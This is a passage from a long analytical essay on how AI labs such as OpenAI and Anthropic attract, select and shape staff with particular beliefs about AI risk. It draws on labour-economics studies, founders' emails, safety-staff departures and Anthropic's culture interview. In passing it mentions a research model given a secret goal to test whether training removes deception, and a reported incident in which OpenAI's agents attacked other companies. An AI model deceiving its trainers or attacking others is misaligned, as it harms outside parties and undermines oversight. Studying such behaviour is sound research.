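A social mission can also attract applicants to an ordinary company. For *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility* (2019), Hedblom, Hickman and List set up a firm and varied its job advertisements. Describing the work as socially oriented brought in about 25% more applicants, roughly the same effect as a 36% pay rise, and the people it attracted were more productive. In field experiments for *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements* (2016), Burbano found that online workers would accept lower pay after reading about an employer's social responsibility, and that the best performers lowered their pay demands the most.

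Such a message does not necessarily make people behave better at work. List and Momeni (2020), in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, employed more than 1,500 workers and found that 24% more of them acted against the firm's interests when it promoted its social responsibility. Perhaps people who feel they are already doing good allow themselves to cut corners elsewhere. Whatever the reason, a lab can't assume that a safety mission that attracts conscientious applicants will also keep them conscientious once they are hired.

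### Working for a side one opposes

Employees normally choose their employer, so a mission-driven workforce may work hard because of the mission or because hard workers joined. *Motivating Agents* (Carpenter and Gong, 2013) removed that choice by randomly assigning 207 students at Middlebury College in Vermont to work for Barack Obama or Mitt Romney during the 2012 US presidential campaign. Carpenter and Gong had recorded the students' party preferences weeks earlier. The students addressed and stuffed campaign letters to independent voters in Ohio for 15 minutes. Everyone received $20, and some also received 50 cents or a dollar for each finished letter.

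| Average letters finished | $20 only | $20 plus a payment per letter |
|---|---|---|
| Working for their own side | 14.65 | 16.57 |
| Working for the other side | 6.33 | 11.75 |

Students working for their own side produced 72% more than those working for the other side. Many in the second group refused to work, and without the payment per letter, close to half of them finished nothing. Only one student in the whole experiment refused to work for their own side. The payment made little difference to what students produced for their own side, but it nearly doubled what they produced for the other.

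Carpenter and Gong also compared supporters and opponents with students who cared little about either candidate. Supporters produced about a quarter more than the indifferent students, and opponents produced 43% less. An employer with a contested mission therefore loses more by hiring an opponent than it gains by hiring a supporter. This gives it a commercial reason to ask job applicants about its mission, as Anthropic does in its culture interview, even if it doesn't want a staff that agrees about everything. For a rich company, paying opponents well may be cheaper than screening them out.

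The students' party preferences after the session closely matched those in the earlier survey, with a correlation of 0.9. But an hour-long experiment is a poor test of whether a job changes people's views. A campaign is also a simpler employer than an AI lab. Almost every student thought the two parties differed in important ways, and they agreed on which candidate held which positions, whereas two people equally afraid of AI can disagree about whether a given lab is on their side.

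### Measuring people before and after they enter

In *Are Political Economists Selfish and Indoctrinated?*, Frey and Meier (2003) found that economics students at the University of Zurich did not become less generous as they progressed, although many economists think that studying economics makes people more selfish. They looked at whether about 28,000 students chose to give money to two social funds over five semesters, and compared beginners with people who had taken years of courses. Business students gave the least, and Frey and Meier attributed the whole difference to who chose the subject, not to the teaching.

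Donations are a narrow measure, however. A student could come to think much better of markets, or much worse of charity, and still make the same choice about donating each term. Frey and Meier might have found more change if they had asked about opinions.

Military service had a clearer effect. Young German men once had to do a period of public service and could choose the armed forces or civilian work. Jackson, Thoemmes and colleagues (2012), in *Military Training and Personality Trait Development*, measured the personalities of a large group of them in high school, before the choice, and again after they had served. In high school, the future recruits were already less anxious, less open to new experiences and less agreeable, meaning less warm and cooperative, than those who later chose civilian work.

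After training, the recruits were less agreeable than these starting differences could explain, so part of the gap was present on arrival and part appeared during service. The change during service did not fade when the men returned to study or civilian jobs, and it was still there five years later. Joshua Jackson, who led the study, described the personality changes as small in Washington University in St. Louis' *Military service changes personality, makes vets less agreeable*.

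The recruits' other traits also changed, but they changed in the same way among men who had gone into civilian work. Jackson and his colleagues, quoted in The Psychologist, suggest that the maturity people credit to military training may come from "the specific time period of young adulthood". Without the civilian group, people would have credited the army with these changes, just as they might credit a lab with a change of opinion that happened everywhere.

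How much of the difference was present on arrival and how much developed later thus varied with what the researchers measured. In Zurich all of it was present on arrival, and in Germany the split depended on the trait. Ashraf and colleagues cite a study of a single firm by the economist Edward Lazear, in which attracting different workers and giving workers a stronger incentive each had an effect of 22%. There is no reason to expect a standard split that would apply to AI labs.

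### Party politics across American employers

The largest studies of sorting by opinion concern political parties. Justin Frake, Reuben Hurst and Max Kagan linked American voter registrations to more than 100 million online employment profiles, according to the University of Maryland's Robert H. Smith School of Business (2026). Their main result is that the average Democrat's coworkers are 11.7 percentage points more Democratic than the average Republican's (Marginal Revolution, *Democrats are more politically segregated than are Republicans*, 2026).

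When people in the same place, industry and occupation are compared, the difference falls to 2.9 points, about the same as the equivalent figure for men and women. Roughly three-quarters of the political segregation therefore comes from where people live and what kind of work they do. Occupation could likewise explain much of the gap between a lab's staff and the general public.

Sorting seems to be stronger among people who care more about politics and have more choice. The gap was 14.8 points among people who donate to political causes, 11.6 among those who do not, and 14.7 among senior executives. It barely changed over time, from 11.1 points in 2012 to 11.0 in 2024.

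These figures show that people with similar politics work together, but not whether their politics were similar before they joined. *Political Sorting in the U.S. Labor Market* addresses that question with a panel of 34.5 million people, built from voter files and online résumés. Democrats and Republicans chose different careers and employers, and partisans' coworkers were 10% more likely to share their party than local voting patterns would predict. The study also used the timing of job changes to test whether a new workplace altered people's politics, and found that workers with no firm party commitment adopted those of their new workplace.

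So both mechanisms operate, and people who arrive without a settled view are the most open to influence. At an AI lab, this would be a new engineer who has never thought much about catastrophic risk from AI. Safety-motivated recruits and committed accelerationists, like registered partisans, have mostly made up their minds.

The public dataset *VRscores* shows the partisan leaning of more than 534,000 American employers and covers 24.5 million of their workers. It could be built because voters register with a party and millions of people post their employment history online. There is no similar register of people's beliefs about AI risk, so nobody can build an equivalent dataset for those beliefs.

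### How far the findings apply to AI labs

A recruiting pitch can change who applies to an AI lab, as one did for jobs in Zambia. Hiring for talent there restored the share of devoted people, because able people could earn more elsewhere and their applying was a sign of devotion. That may not carry over to a lab that pays its best researchers more than anyone else would. Applying to such a lab is weak evidence of a person's motives, so choosing the most talented applicants would not restore the share of devoted people.

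The studies of political party, like the personality studies described earlier, probably understate how strongly people sort on AI risk, because most employers have nothing to do with politics. A frontier lab is more like the campaigns in Carpenter and Gong's experiment, where close to half of the flat-pay workers who opposed the campaign refused to do any of the work.

The larger difference is that p(doom) is an estimate, while personality traits and party loyalties are not. A recruit who becomes less agreeable has not learned that his old score was wrong. But a p(doom) of 5% can be too low or too high, and people should change it when they see good evidence.

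The bean exercise in Zambia is the closest match because it measured beliefs about a factual question. The ministry knew how promotion worked, and after it told everyone, the two groups came to agree. But nobody knows whether AI will cause a catastrophe, so no lab can settle that question for its staff in a training course.

Partial evidence may not bring people together even if they all see the same evidence and reason well. Suppose two engineers join a lab, one with a p(doom) of 5% and the other with 50%. Both see an unreleased model do something alarming, and both think it three times as likely to happen if AI is heading for catastrophe as if it is not. Under the standard rule for updating probabilities, each multiplies their odds by three:

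new odds = old odds × 3

The first engineer goes from 5% to 14% and the second from 50% to 75%. They have learned the same thing, yet the gap between them has grown from 45 percentage points to 61. Four such results in total, each independent of the others, would bring them to 81% and 99%. Differences that people had before they joined can therefore last through years of shared and honest learning, so it is harder to conclude from a lasting gap between two labs that one staff is ignoring the evidence.

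At a lab where the average p(doom) is 25%, pressure from colleagues would raise the first engineer's estimate and lower the second's, whereas the alarming result raises both. The studies of students and recruits did not need to separate the effect of colleagues from the effect of evidence, because they looked at generosity and agreeableness, which are not beliefs that evidence could change.

Lab staff also get much of their evidence from an employer that chooses what to show them and has a stake in their conclusions. Inside information may make their estimates better than an outsider's, but it could make them worse if, for example, a team sees every test its safety measures pass and few that they fail. Outsiders who cannot see the same material cannot directly check the estimates.

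Asking people after they leave may not separate knowledge from conformity, because conformity may not wear off. The change in the German recruits was still there five years after training, long after anyone could enforce it. A former employee who is still alarmed or reassured years later may have learned something true or may only have kept a habit of mind.

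## OpenAI: the founding pitch of 2015 and the safety staff who left

OpenAI never tested its recruiting pitch as the Zambian government tested its posters, but its founders discussed the pitch by email, and much of that correspondence is now public. Elon Musk, who helped start the lab in 2015 and left its board in 2018, later sued over what he saw as a betrayal of its founding agreement. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects messages from the case and others that OpenAI published in its own defence. Each side chose what to release with a lawsuit in mind, so the record has gaps. But the founders were writing to one another, not to recruits, so the messages are better evidence of the pitch's purpose than anything on a careers page.

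### An announcement written for researchers

In May 2015 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, told Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google got there first. He thought they could recruit many of the field's top fifty people if a non-profit held the technology on the world's behalf and the researchers earned what a start-up might pay. A month later he wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement", and that Musk's public support would help with recruiting even if Musk had no time to do more. By November Altman planned a rule requiring the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. In an email published by OpenAI (2024), he proposed mentioning this rule in researchers' employment contracts.

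The public announcement had a different emphasis. Greg Brockman, a co-founder who handled much of the early hiring, thought it mattered most that the message appealed to researchers, "or at least the subset we want to hire". Three days before the launch, Musk wrote above his draft of the opening paragraphs, "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent." His draft and Altman's revision both described a non-profit with no duty to make money, which would spread AI widely so that a few people did not control it. Both included an admission that the pay was low and a hope that the best researchers would care more about the goal and the structure.

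Neither draft mentioned that AI might be dangerous. The announcement could have attracted researchers who had never thought about extinction as well as those whose main fear was Google. A pitch like this selects applicants by their attitudes toward money and corporate power. It raises the share of recruits who worry about AI risk only if those attitudes tend to go with such worry, or if recruits hear more about safety in conversation than they read in the press.

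The low pay also helped select who joined. OpenAI's first offers were for $175,000 a year. Facebook's AI lab had verbally offered one founding member about $1.25 million, and Ian Goodfellow, whom Brockman was trying to hire from Google, earned $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock. On launch day Altman heard that DeepMind, Google's AI lab in London, was about to make everyone large counteroffers. He proposed raises, though he believed the staff were "all motivated by the mission". He told Musk they were joking that DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side. The next day OpenAI raised each salary by $100,000 and asked staff to promise personally to ignore all counteroffers.

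People who turn down a million dollars for a job that pays a fraction of it presumably want something else from the work. Ashraf and colleagues made the same inference about talented Zambians who applied for village health work. But the lower pay doesn't show what these researchers wanted, and their own accounts are mostly second-hand. According to Fortune (2023), Musk said he had worked hard to recruit Ilya Sutskever, who became chief scientist, to OpenAI, which Musk then imagined as an open-source non-profit that would counterbalance Google. Goodfellow told Brockman that money was not his main concern but that he wanted to be able to buy a house. None of these accounts mentions fear of catastrophe, though the founders had little reason to write it down for one another.

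The pay cut soon became a weaker filter on who joined. In February 2016 Brockman asked whether to tell a Facebook engineer on $800,000 a year to come only if he was excited enough to accept lower pay. Musk replied that they should offer more and do whatever it took, because otherwise DeepMind would beat them.

### Openness and the 2016 email

In January 2016 a correspondent whose name is redacted in the court documents warned Musk that making AI open source would not solve the safety problem and might increase the risk to the world. Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders, and Sutskever replied within the hour. As he understood the worry, AI might improve very suddenly (a "hard takeoff"), and safe AI might be harder to build than unsafe AI. If OpenAI had published everything, someone unscrupulous with enough hardware could then build an unsafe AI first.

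Sutskever told Musk that the lab should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and Musk answered "Yup." Sutskever wrote that the "open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from the result, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He still thought sharing everything was the right strategy in the short term, and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes".

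Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI published this exchange in March 2024 to show that Musk had agreed to the change. The founders seem to have believed in openness for several reasons, and they knew from the start that it would probably end. TheWrap's *After Elon Musk’s Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI* goes somewhat further than the evidence in concluding that openness had been "mostly a recruiting tactic". In March 2016 Brockman drafted an answer for *Wired* arguing that giving research away was, for the time being, the best thing for the world, and that the lab might later hold back dangerous technology. Musk thought that spreading AI widely would protect people from any one company.

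OpenAI was therefore attracting some people with an openness that its leaders expected to reduce. Those recruits would have had a reason to leave as the lab became more secretive. People who worried about catastrophe might have welcomed the secrecy, since Sutskever's reason for it was safety. Recruits drawn by openness and recruits drawn by safety could therefore have left at different times.

### The Charter and the moral high ground

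The danger of AI became a larger part of OpenAI's case for itself after 2017, when the founders fell out with Musk over who would control a proposed for-profit company. In January 2018 Brockman wrote to him that "our biggest tool is the moral high ground". He thought that to keep it, OpenAI should try to remain a non-profit and put more effort into safety than the "fig leaf" he saw at other institutions. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," he added. He also told Musk that the lab lost people almost entirely over pay.

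In April 2018 Altman sent Musk a draft of the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles that the lab planned to publish the following week. In it, OpenAI stated that its main duty was to humanity and warned that the last stage of AGI development could become a race that left no time for safety. OpenAI promised to stop competing with any project that shared its values, cared about safety and came close to building AGI first, and to help that project instead. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

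The Charter also argued for building AGI. It said that policy work and safety advocacy would not be enough, and that OpenAI had to be at the cutting edge to affect how AGI changes society. The Charter therefore argued for both of the beliefs that a safety-motivated applicant needs, while the 2015 announcement had argued for neither. This made the Charter much better suited to attracting people worried about AI risk, though it also gave ambitious researchers without those worries a respectable reason to work on AGI.

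In March 2019 OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company, in which investors and employees could earn a limited return. All of them had to sign agreements that the Charter came first, even if that reduced the value of their own stakes. The lab then had about 100 staff, working on capabilities, safety and policy. Altman wrote in the draft announcement that one reason for the change was to attract employees with "startup-like equity." New recruits no longer had to choose between the mission and the money, so accepting an offer revealed less about their motives.

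The emails also contain some evidence that staff changed their beliefs about AI risk because of what they saw at work. In April 2018 Shivon Zilis, who kept Musk informed about the lab, told him that a sharp improvement in OpenAI's bot for the video game Dota was making people inside worry that AGI would arrive sooner than they had thought. This account is second-hand, and the worry was about timing.

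### The people who left and their reasons

OpenAI first lost a large number of safety-minded staff in 2020 and 2021, when a group left to found Anthropic. Lazzaro (2024), in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*, attributes their departure to concern that OpenAI was putting commerce ahead of safety. Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI since 2017, also left in 2021.

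In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Anonymous sources told Bloomberg that he and Sutskever, a board member, disagreed about how quickly to sell AI products and how to limit the harm they might do. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter calling for Altman's return, and he was soon back. Signing the letter did not necessarily mean opposing caution. Employees could sign because they trusted Altman, feared for their shares or wanted the company to survive, however likely they thought an AI catastrophe was. One of the earliest signatories was Miles Brundage, who led the company's work on preparing for AGI and resigned a year later.

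The best-known departures came in 2024. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team, resigned in the same week in May. OpenAI had set up the team the year before to work out how to control AI systems more capable than people. Leike wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had disagreed with the leadership about the company's core priorities for some time (Fortune, 2024). Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, had left in April, and the researcher William Saunders had left earlier in the year (Fortune, 2024). The table covers the departures whose reasons are at least partly public.

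| Person | Left | Role at OpenAI | Public reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | By May 2024 | Safety researcher | OpenAI reportedly fired him for leaking |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | April 2024 | Governance researcher | Thought OpenAI was near AGI and unprepared |
| Ilya Sutskever | May 2024 | Chief scientist | No public criticism of OpenAI's approach to safety |
| Jan Leike | May 2024 | Head of alignment | Thought products had taken priority over safety |
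| Suchir Balaji | August 2024 | Researcher | Copyright |
| Miles Brundage | October 2024 | Head of AGI readiness | Limits on what he could publish, among others |
| Steven Adler | By January 2025 | Safety researcher | Thought the labs were gambling with humanity |

Leike, Kokotajlo and Adler clearly left over catastrophic risk. Sutskever's reasons are less clear. Nolan (2025) notes that he had often stressed the difficulty of making AI safe and was said to be a driving force behind Altman's dismissal, but had not publicly criticised the company's approach. Brundage worked on the dangers of AGI, but according to Fortune (2024) he had run into trouble over the research he wanted to publish, which could frustrate a researcher in any field. Balaji, who had been at OpenAI for nearly four years, objected to its use of copyrighted material, so he does not belong among the safety departures. Mira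 Murati, the chief technical officer, surprised the company by leaving in September 2024 along with two leading researchers, one of whom later came back.

Stated reasons for leaving are also incomplete evidence. Lazzaro recounts that OpenAI had made employees sign strict non-disparagement agreements, so some who left over risk may have said nothing. Others may have had several reasons and given the most honourable one.

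Leike joined Anthropic before the end of May 2024, in a role that Lazzaro thought sounded almost identical to his old one. He wrote on X that he would "continue the superalignment mission" there. He seems to have lost faith in OpenAI while still trusting Anthropic, and nothing in his departure suggests that he had become more afraid of AI or had turned against frontier labs. His move made OpenAI's staff slightly less worried about AI on average and Anthropic's slightly more, without changing the average across the industry.

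Lazzaro took the move as a sign that a lab's safety record might become a factor in the competition for talent. One prominent researcher's decision isn't enough to establish that, and Anthropic's advantage may not last. Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI employee, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the frontier labs of "gambling with our lives", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

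### "Nearly half" of the AGI-safety staff

In August 2024 Kokotajlo said that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had once focused on the long-term risks of superpowerful AI had left in the previous several months (Goldman 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). This became the most-quoted figure for the departures. People who repeated it soon rounded it to "half", and some changed it to "more than half".

The figure is Kokotajlo's own estimate. He had worked with many of these people and probably knew most of them, so he was in a good position to count. But he had resigned in April over the company's handling of risk, so he was counting from outside and had a view to defend. OpenAI publishes no list of who works on AGI safety, and the count depends on who is included. Someone who makes today's chatbot refuse dangerous requests does safety work, but might not belong in a group defined by work on superpowerful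 AI.

According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI*, Kokotajlo believed that his former colleagues left because, like him, they thought OpenAI was "fairly close" to AGI and not ready for it. He was making an informed guess about their motives and did not explain each resignation.

OpenAI did not respond when Fortune asked for comment on the May resignations. That month, two of its board members, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, defended Altman against a former director's charge that he had misinformed the board about safety processes. They wrote that in six months of near-daily contact they had found him "highly forthcoming". Their defence concerned his candour, so it does not establish whether safety researchers were leaving faster than other staff.

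An exact count of departures would not show whether safety staff left at an unusually high rate unless we also knew the rate for everyone else. If half the AGI-safety staff left, that is five times the rate of other staff if a tenth of them left, but only 1.5 times if a third did. In the second case, much of the exodus would be ordinary turnover in a fast-moving industry. The ratio was probably well above one, since several people left within weeks of each other with the same complaint, but no published figure gives its size.

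### Teams that closed

OpenAI also closed several teams whose work included safety. It dissolved Superalignment in May 2024, less than a year after promising it 20% of the company's computing power. Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that the team never received the promised resources. OpenAI closed the AGI Readiness team in October 2024, when Brundage resigned. The Next Web reports that in February 2026 the company disbanded Mission Alignment after 16 months and gave its leader, Joshua Achiam, the title of "chief futurist".

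When a lab closes a team, its members don't always leave the company. OpenAI moved all seven employees of its Mission Alignment team to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, whose writer discloses that his boyfriend works at Anthropic. The Next Web calls the team Superalignment's successor, but Platformer describes its purpose as promoting the company's mission, whereas Superalignment worked on how to control superhuman AI. Counting closed teams as if they were resignations would overstate the change in who works at OpenAI.

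Senior safety staff continued to leave. Andrea Vallone, who led safety research on mental health, left about a year after Brundage. Her field concerns harm to present-day users, so her departure does not obviously affect how many people at OpenAI fear human extinction from AI. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, left in 2026 when OpenAI merged safety with research. OpenAI said the merger would give safety work a "more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions".

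The same list is also evidence that OpenAI kept hiring and promoting safety staff. It could lose a head of safety every year or so only because it kept appointing new ones, and it created Mission Alignment four months after it dissolved Superalignment. Nobody has measured whether the replacements were as worried about AI risk as the people they replaced.

### Whether the remaining staff were less worried

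The claim that these exits left a less worried workforce could mean that OpenAI's staff are less worried than they were in 2023, or that they are less worried than they would have been if nobody had left. The second is almost certainly true, at least slightly, because removing people who think the risk is high lowers the average level of worry. How much it fell depends more on hiring than on the resignations.

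A hypothetical lab has 800 staff, about as many as OpenAI had in late 2023, and 200 of them are worried about AI risk. Thirty of the worried staff resign, and the lab then grows to 1,700 people, as OpenAI did within about a year.

| Stage | Staff | Worried | Worried share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the resignations | 800 | 200 | 25% |
| After 30 worried people resign | 770 | 170 | 22% |
| At 1,700, if 25% of new hires are worried | 1,700 | 402 | 24% |
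| At 1,700, if 10% of new hires are worried | 1,700 | 263 | 15% |

If nobody had resigned and 10% of new hires were worried, the share of worried staff would still have fallen to 17%. The resignations account for about two percentage points of the drop and the new hires for the other eight. By July 2026 LinkedIn listed more than 10,000 OpenAI employees, so even if everyone from late 2023 had stayed, they would make up only about 7% of the company.

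As Schneider's model would suggest, the departures could still have had a large effect through recruitment, because a public resignation like Leike's in 2024 gave worried researchers a good reason to apply elsewhere. The OpenAI employee who commented on the essay about irresponsible companies guessed that many such people refuse to join. He also wrote that the company had roughly doubled every year he had been there, and that newcomers from Google or Amazon settle into small enclaves with their old employers' culture. He thought most people had no strong beliefs about where their work was heading and cared more about pay, family and pleasant colleagues.

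He disputed that OpenAI pushes worried people out. As far as he knew, the company had arguably fired only Aschenbrenner for acting on beliefs about extinction, and the circumstances were complicated. Most of the others, he said, had felt sidelined or unhappy and chosen to leave. Another reader replied that a company in effect filters out worried people if its signals keep them from applying and make those already there feel sidelined. Both accounts would lead to the same workforce, though they differ over blame.

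The essay, published on the forum LessWrong, gives a reason to be careful about inferring, as people often do, that those who stayed at OpenAI aren't afraid because the company moves fast. The essayist points out that a company that goes bankrupt and a company that destroys the world are both worth nothing to their shareholders. Judged only by its finances, a firm should therefore prefer a small chance of ending the world to certain bankruptcy, even if every employee would choose bankruptcy.

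Such a firm could still take the gamble for several ordinary reasons. High pay overcomes some reluctance. An employee may see no point in refusing alone because she expects to be replaced, although a refusal by everyone would work. Managers can also keep information about the danger within a small team, then leave that team short of resources until its members quit. This last mechanism resembles what Leike and Fortune reported about Superalignment. All of this could happen at a company where most employees are worried, so OpenAI's decisions are poor evidence of what its employees believe.

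More direct evidence from 2026 suggests that concern about AI remained at OpenAI after Leike left. Several hundred employees signed the July statement on pacing the frontier, including Jakub Pachocki, who had succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist. Pachocki has since written a post about the danger of AI that rapidly improves itself. But the number of worried employees could easily have risen while their share of the company fell. The signers may also have become worried after they joined, perhaps because of the July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked other companies.

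Christiano returned to OpenAI on 9 September 2026, when he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, and its Safety and Security Committee. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reports that he also joined the company's board, but the OpenAI Foundation announced that he would be only a non-voting observer there. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and cautioned that these were rough statements of belief. He thought that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

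He said he joined because OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it rose to the occasion. So at least one very worried person still thought in 2026 that he could help at OpenAI. He said he "now" holds his view of the near-term danger because of recent progress and public evidence from incidents, so he seems to have become more worried while working outside the labs. Some safety researchers were dismayed and expected the position to make him less outspoken about the company.

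His appointment is weak evidence about the staff. He is a director, not an employee, and the Foundation wanted someone "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions", so it chose him partly because his views were unusual. A company would need such a director more if its workforce had become complacent.

Measuring whether OpenAI's staff became less worried would have required asking them the same questions before November 2023 and again after the departures of 2024. The questions would need to cover confidence in OpenAI as well as p(doom), since Leike's case suggests that confidence in the company can fall while the estimate of danger stays the same. Researchers would also need to have recorded the views of those who resigned, before they left, and of the thousands who joined afterwards, when they arrived. OpenAI could have collected this through staff surveys and exit interviews, but it has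 published no such data. The nearest substitutes are the 2023 letter about Altman and the 2026 statement, but employees were responding to a different question in each.

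## Anthropic: the founding story, the culture interview and rapid growth

Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's vice-president of research, left with six colleagues, and together they founded Anthropic in 2021. These first staff brought their views on AI with them, so any initial difference in views between Anthropic's staff and OpenAI's came from selection. Anthropic now employs more than 5,000 people, most of whom joined after 2024, and it is harder to tell whether it still attracts and hires people who think as the founders did.

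### Why the founders left

In Fortune's *Anthropic's CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023), Amodei said that a group inside OpenAI held two beliefs more strongly than most of their colleagues. The first was that models would keep improving, almost without end, as developers used more computing power. The second was that computing power alone would not teach a model what to value, so work on alignment and safety was also needed. He said the people who shared these beliefs trusted one another and left to start a company on that basis. Asked whether he was an optimist, Amodei guessed that things would go "really well", but he put the chance that they would go wrong at 10% or 20%.

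Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025) says more bluntly that the seven founders left over disagreements about AI safety. According to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*, they wanted a company that put safety first from the start, and they believed that leading on safety meant building advanced models as well as writing papers. When Vox's reporter visited, the researcher Evan Hubinger was working on a version of Claude with a secret goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. His team wanted to test whether standard training would remove the deception, and that test requires a capable model.

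Anyone who finds this account convincing probably expects powerful AI soon, thinks it dangerous, and believes that a careful company can make it safer by building it. A safety-motivated applicant needs the last two beliefs. The story can therefore sort applicants by their beliefs even if nobody at Anthropic uses it as a slogan. Amodei says the founders deliberately avoided slogans, and Natixis (2026), an investment firm, quotes him denying that they ever asked what was "the most crazy, idealistic thing we can say" to bring in recruits.

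### The case against that story

Some people who share the founders' fears reject their account. They mainly complain that the founders did as much as anyone to start the race they now warn about. Amodei co-led the OpenAI team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, the forerunners of ChatGPT. In January 2020 he and three other future founders published a paper on "scaling laws", which showed how a model's performance improves as its developers add data, computing power and parameters.

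The journalist Karen Hao writes in her book on OpenAI that, during the same period, Amodei argued for scaling up the lab's language model as fast as possible but not releasing it immediately, so that the lab would have time to make it safe while it was ahead. Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with ten thousand chips, and he wanted to use all of them at once for GPT-3, but some colleagues thought a gradual approach would be more measured and scientific. Hao reports that GPT-3 prompted researchers at Google and Meta to ask for similar resources, and that DeepMind put more resources into scaling.

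The founders' defenders reply that someone else would soon have done the same. Critics answer that Google invented the underlying technique and still did not commit to it until ChatGPT appeared. The record supports the critics on what the founders did, and Amodei himself puts scaling first among the beliefs that united the group. One critic estimates that the founders sped up AI development by at least several years, but any such figure is a guess because nobody can rerun the history without them.

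A second complaint concerns what Anthropic told its early backers. Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who invested in the company, came away from talks with Amodei believing that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which it said advanced that frontier. Some employees have since said that holding back was a priority at the time but never an explicit promise.

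These disputes affect who applies. Anthropic can recruit heavily among people worried about AI risk while others who are just as worried stay away because they believe the critics. When the two groups disagree about Anthropic, their disagreement may predate anything either group learned from watching the company.

### Where worried recruits came from

Anthropic could draw on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and had been discussing AI catastrophe for years. Many effective altruists rank extinction from AI among the most important problems. Roose (2023) reported in the *New York Times* article *Anthropic's Claude Is Competing With ChatGPT. Even Its Builders Fear AI* that many of Anthropic's early hires were effective altruists and that much of its start-up money came from rich people connected with the movement.

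80,000 Hours, which grew out of the same movement, steered people more directly. In its review of lab jobs, rewritten in 2024 after the resignations at OpenAI, it tells readers who want to reduce the risk that it is much better to join a company that acknowledges the danger and has teams working on it. It also pointed them to a scorecard on which Anthropic then ranked first and Meta far behind. It advises against most jobs that mainly speed up AI or help a company sell it, unless the reader has great confidence in the company's leaders. People who follow this advice will tend to apply to Anthropic rather than Meta, and for work on safety, security or policy rather than sales. 80,000 Hours also lists such vacancies on its job board.

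According to the review, most lab employees who praise their employer are honest, but "they are selected for their belief in the company's decisions", so a candidate who listens only to them will get a biased picture.

Safety fellowships are another route. MATS, a training programme based in Berkeley, pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, some of them at Anthropic, and Anthropic runs its own fellowship. People who enter such programmes are probably already more worried about AI risk than most researchers, as the Cambridge fellows in Field's survey were.

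Many of these recruits had changed their minds about AI through books, online forums or friends before Anthropic employed them, so from the company's side their worry counts as selection. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who wrote about AI catastrophe for years and then published his reasons for joining Anthropic, is a well-documented case. Nobody has published a count of how many staff came through each route. A network of this kind could have supplied a large part of a company of 300 people, but would be unlikely to do so for one of 5,300.

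### The staff in 2023

Roose spent several weeks at Anthropic shortly before the company released a new version of Claude in July 2023. He had expected the usual nerves about a product launch but found employees who were frightened by what they were building. Some compared themselves to Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. Roose said he felt like a restaurant critic who found that the kitchen staff wanted to talk only about food poisoning. Willison (2023) quoted his line that "dread was a dominant theme".

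Roose's article is based on conversations rather than a survey. He could talk only to people the company let him meet, and anxious staff make a better story than calm ones. He also noted the suspicion that labs stoke fear to advertise how powerful their products are. Still, dread came up in so many conversations over several weeks that it is hard to attribute to a few eccentrics.

The staff had probably brought most of their fear with them. Pasricha reported in *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* that Anthropic had grown from 85 employees to 300 in less than a year, apparently 2023. Many of the people Roose met could only have worked there for a few months, which is little time for a job to make a calm engineer frightened. Those who had come from OpenAI, though, may have developed some of their fear there.

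### Inside the culture interview

Everyone who applies to Anthropic goes through a non-technical culture interview about their values and fit with the company's mission. The most detailed account in English is Axios' *Anthropic candidates face blunt money question* (August 2026), which relies on people familiar with the process, an anonymous applicant and posts on Blind, a site where workers discuss employers anonymously.

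Employees nominated by their colleagues conduct the culture interview. According to a former employee, the company suggests questions but does not fully script them. This may be why applicants remember them differently. Interviewers ask candidates to describe a moral dilemma they have faced and how they handled it. Huxiu's *Anthropic面试禁止使用AI，独特文化面试考察价值观* (2026), a Chinese retelling, adds that interviewers keep asking what the candidate considered and why, and that they respond well to honest accounts of being torn.

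Applicants also recalled questions about money. One was asked how they would feel if Anthropic someday gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock went to zero as a result. Others remembered a milder question about safety decisions that might reduce revenue. A Blind user reported answering that they would not be happy to see the stock go to zero, and that they wanted to do good while building a lasting business. They added that the interviewer "didn't seem to like that answer".

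Huxiu's account is second-hand but has more on AI itself. According to Huxiu, interviewers want to hear about the largest and most basic risks, and candidates who talk only about product flaws rarely pass. Candidates gain marks for making a reasoned case against something Anthropic does. The interviewer may come from any department and can veto someone who has passed every technical round, though Axios does not mention a veto.

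Successful candidates then receive an offer they cannot negotiate. Amodei defends fixed pay in Mint's *Anthropic’s quiet edge in the AI talent war*, arguing that matching the huge sums Meta offered to a few engineers would be unfair to equally talented colleagues whom Meta had not approached.

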